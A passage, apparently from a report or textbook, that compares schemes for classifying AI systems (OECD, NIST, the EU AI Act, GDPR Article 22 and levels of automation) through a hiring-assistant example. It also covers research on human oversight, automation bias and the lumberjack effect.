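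The categories overlap, as Theofanos and colleagues acknowledge. Decision making often starts with a prediction, and digital assistance may include recommendation. Evaluators can focus on the main activity or study the whole combination. Robotic and vehicular automation are at a different level of abstraction from the other categories, and the list includes them for completeness. Vehicular automation also looks rather like a domain.

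To make the list, the three researchers started with common uses in industry, then checked its coverage against a catalogue of NIST projects and lists of AI projects across the federal government. This check couldn't show whether two people would assign the same activities to the same system, and the researchers left further validation to future work.

### The hiring assistant on both forms

On the OECD form, the recruiter is the user and the applicants are the people affected. The recruiter can ignore the assistant's ranking in review mode, but applicants can't opt out of it in any mode. The system could affect human rights, including freedom from discrimination and access to work. The business function is human resource management, and the data are personal, identifiable and mostly unstructured. The model is statistical and generative, and comes from a third party. Deployment is narrow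 if the form is completed for one company's installation, but could be broad if it is completed for the vendor's product.

The task is less clear. The OECD gives recruitment systems as an example of reasoning with knowledge structures, which it associates with causal reasoning and techniques beyond machine learning. That description fits an old-fashioned expert system better than a language model. Forecasting may fit the ranking better, since the OECD's examples of forecasting include finding matches in data. Interaction support covers the letters. But the OECD's experts put GPT-3 under reasoning with knowledge structures, so a careful person could do the same here.

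NIST's categories fit more easily. Writing the letters is content creation, summarising each candidate's strengths is content synthesis, and sending the letters is process automation. The ranking is harder to place because NIST distinguishes between recommending options and selecting a course of action.

| | Review mode | Delay mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD action autonomy | Low | Medium | High |
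| NIST activity for the ranking | Recommendation | Recommendation or decision making | Decision making |

The OECD form therefore separates the three modes that Hintze's types could not. The NIST list has no scale of autonomy, but it partly captures differences in autonomy by separating recommendation from decision making.

Neither scheme covers the assistant's tools and permissions. If the vendor gave it access to the payroll as well as an email account, the OECD entry for autonomy could stay the same while the possible damage grew. A single autonomy level also doesn't fit an AI agent that searches files freely but needs approval to spend money, which is one reason later schemes describe agents along several dimensions.

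The OECD doesn't appear to have revised the framework for agents in 2025 or 2026, and its website still presents the 2022 version. Its work on agents has gone into separate papers, beginning in February 2026 with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions of agents with the OECD's definition of an AI system. An OECD blog post on that paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work with little supervision, so the hiring assistant would be an AI agent but not agentic AI. The post mentions that a classification by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact could build on the paper. *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, added interviews with organisations about how they develop, use and govern such systems.

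### A form without duties

A descriptive form can make people specify which system they mean. Researchers often don't, as Rystrøm and colleagues found when they reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government. They selected the most-cited papers for each year from 2019 to 2025 in leading journals of public administration and digital government, then excluded those that only used AI as a research method or did not really study it.

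The reviewers used a language model to draft a list of each paper's main claims, and human coders then judged which of five types of system each claim was about. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box and black-box systems both learn their rules, but experts can inspect only those of glass-box systems. General-purpose systems adapt a broadly trained model to many jobs, and agentic systems also pursue goals and act on their surroundings.

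Fifty of the 91 papers (55%) gave too little detail to tell which type the researchers had studied. For example, Aoki's 2020 study of chatbots calls them "narrow AI" without establishing whether they followed a script or had learned to recognise what users wanted. About 31% of the papers used one type to motivate the research and then studied another, and 41% drew at least one conclusion that was too general for the system they examined. None of the 91 papers studied AI agents, though choosing papers by citations favours older topics.

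A second reviewer rechecked the claims behind these figures and removed 20 of the 148 criticisms. The reviewer couldn't add any, which makes the figures conservative in one respect. But one faulty claim was enough to count against a whole paper, and the team didn't measure how often two coders agreed independently. The exact percentages depend on the team's judgement, but the problem is clearly common.

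"AI in recruitment" would describe both a company that trains its own CV screener and the company with the hiring assistant, which has bought access to a model that another firm trained. The difference can matter a great deal. Amazon's abandoned CV screener, which Rystrøm et al. class as a black box, learned from ten years of CVs and marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports. A company that trains its own screener at least controls the data and can look there for the cause, but the company with the hiring assistant probably can't see the training data at all.

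Organisations have used the official forms without being legally required to complete them. According to the OECD, two British health bodies adapted its framework to help decide which technologies to assess in full. The OECD also drew on the framework when designing a common way to report AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, that work began with 88 possible criteria and ended with 29, and the resulting reporting framework is non-binding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *AI Use Case Library* uses NIST's categories to sort examples of AI projects at nonprofits.

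The OECD framework doesn't cover how an organisation should govern a system, reduce its risks or comply with rules. It links each dimension to a group of people, such as developers to the model and system integrators to the task, which suggests whom to question after a mistake but doesn't make any of them answerable. A company could record that its hiring assistant has high autonomy, may discriminate and gives applicants no way to opt out, and then change nothing. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a system's class can bring legal obligations. An honest mistake on a voluntary form may also go unnoticed, because nobody has to check it. The British employers who wrongly thought their tools only supported decisions would probably have ticked "no action autonomy".

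## The EU AI Act: sorting by application

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and a system's class determines what its makers and users have to do. The Act calls a company a *provider* if it puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* if it uses one in its work. In the hiring example, the software vendor is the provider and the employer, which we assume is in the EU, is the deployer.

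### The definition and the bans

A system first has to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which is close to the OECD's. In the current text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system infers its outputs and is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under the Act's preamble, this means only "some degree of independence" from human involvement, which isn't divided into levels. The hiring assistant therefore qualifies in all three modes. A spreadsheet that adds up points awarded by a recruiter doesn't qualify, because it infers nothing.

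Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. A 2026 amendment also banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Those two bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

Several of the bans combine a function with a setting. Using AI to infer people's emotions is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but not in shops. One ban also depends on the human's role. It prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but it doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts.

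None of the bans applies to the hiring assistant. If the vendor added video interviews and scored how nervous each candidate looked, the emotion ban would probably apply, since the European Commission's 2025 guidance on the bans counts recruitment as part of the workplace. Scoring the enthusiasm of a covering letter would still be legal, because the guidance limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices.

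### Two routes to the high-risk class

Most of the Act's duties concern *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can enter this class.

The product route has two conditions. The system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment before it goes on sale. These laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. None of these laws covers the hiring assistant, so this route doesn't apply to it.

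The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. A system's intended purpose must include one of the listed uses; operating in one of the areas isn't enough. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose is the one the provider declares, in its sales material as well as its instructions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

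Recruitment is on the list. The European Commission gives the example of a tool, very similar to the hiring assistant, that compares CVs with job descriptions and gives recruiters scores and rankings. Recruiters are free to override these, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

According to the European Commission, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it can't change what a system is for. The assistant is therefore high-risk in review, delay and direct mode, however free the recruiter is to override it.

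Function alone doesn't decide the class either. Software that matches CVs with vacancies is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to assign candidates. Similar software that a jobseeker uses to find suitable vacancies falls outside the high-risk list, because the jobseeker controls it and no employer sees the results.

A class based on purpose should be easier to agree on than one based on autonomy. Respondents to the OECD's survey disagreed about the credit scorer's autonomy, but to classify it under Annex III they would only have needed to know that it scored people for credit, which is a listed use. However, the method depends on the provider's description, and providers have a reason to describe their products in ways that keep them out of the high-risk class.

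### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that are on the list but pose no significant risk. A provider has to show that its system does one of four kinds of task:

| Exempt task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews |
| Improving the result of work a person has finished | Polishing the wording of a document |
| Finding patterns in past decisions | Checking anonymised hiring records for bias |
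| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing files for later review |

These exemptions depend on function, and they are hard to tell apart. In one of its draft examples, the Commission calls organising CVs in a searchable database a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. A program that does this is exempt either way, but the slip suggests that two careful people might choose different exemptions.

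Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. A provider can't make a system exempt just by requiring someone to approve its output.

The hiring assistant doesn't qualify for the exemption, because its ranking materially influences who gets an interview. It also profiles people by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, and the Act never exempts a listed system that does this. The vendor couldn't avoid the rules by selling the ranking and the letter-writing as separate programs, because the Commission would assess linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. It applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions. An email program that only acknowledges applications could be exempt if it was genuinely separate.

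Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. A provider that claims one must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products, but the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

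The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. That seems fair for hiring, since the Omnibus postponed the duties without changing which hiring tools are high-risk.

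Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If the vendor releases the hiring assistant in 2027 and does not change its design, it can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements. Software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

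### Duties and human oversight

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data used to develop it, write technical documentation and instructions, make sure the system keeps logs, and test its accuracy and security. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the required assessment without an outside inspector. Breaking these rules can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

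Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a human in the loop. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

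Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The assistant's mode therefore affects what the vendor has to build, even though it doesn't affect the assistant's class. In review mode, the vendor might require the recruiter to open each CV before she can approve a rejection. That wouldn't work in direct mode, where the vendor might instead hold back uncertain cases or make it easy to reopen a rejected application. The Act doesn't specify which measures each level of autonomy requires, so the vendor has to justify its own choice.

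The deployer has to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Article 26 also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a company gives a recruiter ten minutes to review two hundred applications, it hasn't given her much support, and a failure of oversight would be more the company's fault than hers.

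The Act thus assigns each party's duties before any harm occurs, but it doesn't compensate the rejected applicant, because fines go to the state. The applicant can ask the company to explain the assistant's role in the decision, but would need another law, such as anti-discrimination law, to claim damages. The EU's new product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damage to property and lost data. Some scholars would rather link liability to a system's autonomy.

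### Why general-purpose models needed their own rules

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. A scheme that classifies systems by their purpose is hard to apply to a model with no particular purpose. The language model in the hiring assistant can also write poems and explain tax forms. Classifying it by its riskiest possible use would make every general-purpose model high-risk, but classifying it by its declared purpose would let its developer avoid all duties by not declaring one.

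Parliament and the member states' governments therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. It requires developers to document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, must also test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

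The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total by a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would exceed the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25.

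For general-purpose models, the Act goes back to ranking by capability, using training computation as a proxy. Developers can estimate this before training is finished, and two engineers with the same records should get similar answers. But it is only a rough measure of capability, because better methods produce more capable models with the same computation, and some models improve after training by spending longer on each answer. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. When designating a model, it may consider the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

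The EU AI Act has no separate class for AI agents. It classifies a hiring agent by its use in hiring, like any other hiring tool. The Digital Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under "emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes that describe which systems an outside assessment body is qualified to check.

### When the use changes

Suppose the company never buys the hiring assistant, and a recruiter instead pastes CVs into a general office chatbot and asks it to rank them. The chatbot's developer may never have mentioned recruitment.

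Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company would then have to produce technical documentation for a system that it didn't build and can't inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article. They may clarify how much a company must do to change the purpose, since one recruiter's experiment differs from a written policy of ranking all applicants this way.

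The draft guidelines on classification also put some responsibility on the chatbot's developer. If the developer's materials present the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Excluding these uses in the terms of service won't help if the advertising shows recruiters sorting CVs with the chatbot.

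A clear exclusion does help the original provider, though. Under the amended Article 25, it must normally give the new provider documentation, warnings about known faults and access for testing, but it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. That is reasonable for the original provider, which shouldn't have to support a use it has ruled out. But it also means that a company that ignores the exclusion and misuses a chatbot will know less about the chatbot's faults than a company with permission to adapt it.

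### How many systems could be classified

The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, used the draft Act to classify 106 AI systems from various business functions. In a study published in March 2023, it judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% for the market. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety.

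These figures date from when lawmakers were still changing the list and the exemptions, so they don't describe the Act as it stands. The Commission has also since published pages of examples. The sample wasn't random, and the study didn't measure whether two people would independently choose the same class. But it does suggest that systems aren't always easy to classify by purpose. For example, knowing that a system is used in a personnel department isn't enough to tell whether it influences who gets a job.

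### Data protection law and "solely" automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that has applied since 2018, does make autonomy decisive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

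Rejecting a job application is a significant enough decision to count, and in direct mode the hiring assistant's decisions are solely automated, so the company needs one of the three grounds. The EU's data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automation to produce a shortlist. A company that fills a few dozen vacancies a year would find it hard to argue that it needs automation.

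The authorities also say that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, so even review mode is safe only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant information. A recruiter who approves all the letters without opening a CV is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, but the decision is probably still solely automated under the GDPR, because the legal question is what she contributes to it, not her position in the process.

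In December 2023 the Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some systems that only give advice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only helped lenders, who made the decisions themselves. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

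The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

The judgment makes it harder to describe the hiring assistant as mere support. If the recruiter draws strongly on the ranking, the ranking may count as the decision even though she signs off each letter. But the court didn't define "strongly", and SCHUFA was a separate company that calculated scores for its own business. A software vendor may process the data only on its customer's behalf, in which case the employer would answer for the decision.

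Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, rewrote this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Employers no longer need one of the three grounds for such decisions unless they use sensitive data, such as information about health, but they must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Direct mode would therefore be easier to justify in Britain than in the EU, as long as the CVs revealed nothing sensitive.

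| | Review mode | Delay mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Solely automated under EU or UK data protection law? | Depends on what the recruiter does | Yes, unless she really considers the candidates | Yes |

The vendor's brochure makes it easy to predict how the AI Act will classify a tool that ranks job candidates. Data protection law depends more on how the tool is used in practice, but an inspector would have to watch the recruiter at work, or at least check how long she spends on each candidate and how often she disagrees with the ranking.

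### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Both laws assume that a person with enough authority and information can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies from several countries.

Green found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials have discretion to override an algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement. He argued that none works reliably. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a superficial check. Officials who have discretion often use it badly, accepting wrong advice and overriding good advice. Efforts to make involvement meaningful usually add explanations or training, and he found little evidence that these make people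 good at spotting an algorithm's errors.

His second argument concerns the policies' effect on public debate. A government can answer objections to a flawed algorithm by saying that a human always makes the final decision. If the human can't really correct the algorithm, this reassurance is false, and it helps the government adopt a system it might otherwise have had to abandon. It also shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the official who makes the final decision.

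Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, but he doesn't conclude that algorithms should run without people. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The argument depends on whether oversight fails because of human limits or because organisations set it up badly. Johann Laux, in an article on "institutionalised distrust" first published in 2023, accepts much of Green's evidence but is more hopeful about the AI Act. He notes that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes checks on them, such as fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) also consider effective oversight possible but demanding. In their account, an overseer needs the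 power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own attention and the right intentions. The recruiter in review mode can change the outcome, but whether she meets the other conditions depends largely on her workload, her employer and the vendor's screen design.

These replies answer Green's pessimism about people better than his point about legitimacy. Even if good oversight is possible, a law could still reassure the public too soon if it lets companies sell a system before anyone has shown that its overseers catch mistakes. The AI Act partly meets his proposal, since the provider must document its oversight measures in advance, but it doesn't require a public vote or hearing on whether an employer should rank people by algorithm.

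### Experiments with recruiters

Nobody can yet measure how well Article 14 works in practice, because it doesn't apply until December 2027. Two experiments published in 2025 tested the assumption behind it.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Their decisions showed less gender bias when the advice was fair, so the improvement came from the system and not from the people checking it. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

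Kyra Wilson and three co-authors at the University of Washington gave 528 people a similar task for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of a particular race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand reduced the effect by 13%.

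The experiments support Green's claim that adding a person doesn't by itself correct a biased system. They are weaker evidence against Article 14, because the participants weren't overseers whom an employer had trained, supported and told to look for errors. The small benefit of the bias test suggests that preparation helps a little, but that the Act's requirement to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias won't be enough. Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier made the latter point in a legal analysis the same year, and questioned whether the law should require awareness of the bias rather than address the risk directly.

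The company could run a similar test on its own recruiters before relying on review mode. It could place a few strong candidates at the bottom of the ranking, with low scores and plausible reasons, and count how many the recruiters still selected.

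## Ten levels of automation: Sheridan and Verplank and their successors

The professionals in those experiments were checking a machine that had already compared the candidates. Engineers who study pilots and plant operators have worked since the 1970s on the same problem of how much of a job a machine can take over before the person working with it stops being a useful check. Their most influential scale comes from research on underwater robots.

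### An undersea problem

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT introduced the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Steering such a vehicle directly can be slow. Radio doesn't carry far through seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, at about 1.5 kilometres per second. An operator who moves the arm of a vehicle 3 kilometres away waits 2 × 3 / 1.5 = 4 seconds to see the result. But the vehicle couldn't do the whole job alone either, because nobody in 1978 knew how to build a robot that intelligent.

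Sheridan and Verplank favoured a compromise called *supervisory control*. The operator gives a short instruction, such as to close a valve, and a computer carries it out using the vehicle's sensors and reports back. The operator and computer can divide a job like this in many ways, and Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten of them by how much the computer does.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the scale its best-known wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase:

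1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts by itself and always informs the person afterwards.
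8. The computer acts by itself and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts by itself and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts by itself, ignoring the person.

Different things change at different points on the scale. Up to level 4, the computer only helps the person choose. If the person doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards. The 1978 version of level 6 was more generous, since the computer had to give the person plenty of time to stop it.

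The hiring assistant is at level 5 in review mode and level 6 in delay mode. In direct mode it is at level 7 if it sends the recruiter a list of the rejections, and at level 8 if the list stays in a log until she looks. Both levels would count as "high" autonomy on the OECD's form, but the difference matters for oversight because at level 8 the recruiter may first hear of a bad rejection when the applicant complains. All ten levels describe what a system's design or settings allow, so in review mode the assistant stays at level 5 even if she approves every letter unread.

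### Four stages

A single rating can describe the automation of a single decision, but a machine can also do a lot of work before the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rated automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor might sound an alarm at an abnormal heartbeat, one program might suggest a diagnosis, another might recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver it. The stages can be automated largely independently, so a doctor could choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis.

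The model was meant to guide designers. A designer picks a level for each stage and considers how it will affect the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would cause, and adjusts the level if necessary.

The hiring assistant would get these ratings:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Degree of automation |
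|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads every CV and letter, and shows the recruiter a list | High in every mode |
| Analysing it | Reduces each candidate to a score with a short reason | High in every mode |
| Choosing an action | Selects whom to invite and whom to reject | Level 5 (review), 6 (delay), 7 or 8 (direct) |
| Carrying it out | Writes and sends the letters | High in every mode |

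The mode affects only the third stage. Even in review mode, the recruiter works from a list that the assistant has condensed and sorted, in which a misread CV looks the same as one read correctly. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI tools often automate a person's decision-making in this way unintentionally. The company could leave more of the judgement to her by automating the second stage less, for example by having the assistant summarise each CV without scoring it.

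### Losing track and losing skill

Operators have to take over when a machine can no longer do its task, and for that they need *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulator, blanking the screens and asking the operator for the current readings. People who mostly watch a machine tend to lose this awareness, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The phrase here refers to the operator's attention, so an operator whose approval is required can still have the problem.

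Operators also gradually lose skill when a system is automated. In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine practice that keeps operators good at a job, but they still have to take over when something unusual happens and they need to be better at it than ever.

Air France Flight 447 showed both problems in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall they never recognised. All 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the two pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

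Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, reviewed a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and judged that 58% involved operators who had lost awareness or dropped out of the loop. A list of accidents can't show how many others automation prevented, but it shows that experienced professionals have this problem too. A recruiter who hasn't read a pile of CVs for two years has a milder version of the same problem, and her newest colleague may never have learned to read them.

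### Experiments on the trade-off

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared levels of automation in the laboratory. Thirty people did a simulated control task while a computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The automation failed several times. Automating implementation improved performance most while the automation worked, but it left people worse at recovering from a failure. Automating selection reduced workload and increased awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

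Other experiments gave mixed results, and in 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, combined 18 experiments, Endsley and Kaber's among them, in a meta-analysis. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level, at a later stage or at more stages. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by each outcome, then measured how well the two rankings matched. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which without ties is

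τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. A value of +1 means that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell every time.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
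| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation therefore went with better routine work and less effort, but also with less awareness and worse performance after a breakdown. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. But the results varied a lot between experiments. Awareness fell in only five of the 11 that measured it, and rose in two.

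The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that co-wrote the meta-analysis. Endsley and Kaber's results also point to a different stage, since their operators recovered worst when the computer took over implementation.

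In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and the operator had to do the task by hand. If the hiring assistant crashed, the recruiter would notice and start reading CVs. A plausible but wrong ranking is the greater danger. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, and the evidence on awareness was weaker.

### Nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results applied to professionals doing complicated work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four earlier studies in nuclear plant simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with faults. A search of the records found 17 occasions when the operators had probably dropped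 out of the loop. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

In another study, in France in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. But the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they didn't have to use the automation.

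The fullest test is in Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of licensed operators used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. A valve stuck open while they were testing the plant's pressure relief system. The automation couldn't continue, and the crew had to close a second valve to keep the plant safe, both then and when further faults followed. Contrary to the lumberjack prediction, the crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

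Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve had failed, not the procedure system. A crew with a better working aid might well handle a broken valve better.
- The awareness questionnaire asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance during the failure.
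- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators' own ratings showed them feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no effect on response time or performance. They also suggested that the operators' ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. Endsley accepted four of the objections but not the one about the valve, because she thought the scenario resembled many real automation failures.

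The study seems too small and indirect to refute the lumberjack effect. But it shows how little evidence there is from professionals at work, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. For hiring, the experiments with biased recommendations are better evidence than either side's control tasks.

### The case against levels

Some critics want to abandon levels. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using them. It argued that levels draw attention to the machine, when every autonomous system is a combination of people and machines. It wanted designers to specify which decisions the computer should make and which people should make, and to allow that division to change between phases of a mission.

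Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues argued in 2013 that a machine's autonomy depends on the task and the situation, and that no machine has a general degree of it. They distinguished the ability to manage without help from freedom from outside control, and said this was true of both. The hiring assistant may need no help with a typed CV but a great deal with a photograph of a handwritten one, even though its setting, and therefore its level of automation, is the same for both.

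Onnasch and her colleagues also acknowledged that the four-stage model can't always be used to rank systems by how automated they are. One system is clearly more automated than another if it is at least as automated at every stage and more so at one or more. But suppose one hiring tool scores all the CVs by itself and leaves the choice to the recruiter, while another leaves the scoring to her and then suggests whom to reject. The first is more automated at the earlier stage and the second at the later stage, so the model provides no way to rank them. None of the 18 experiments compared systems that differed in this way.

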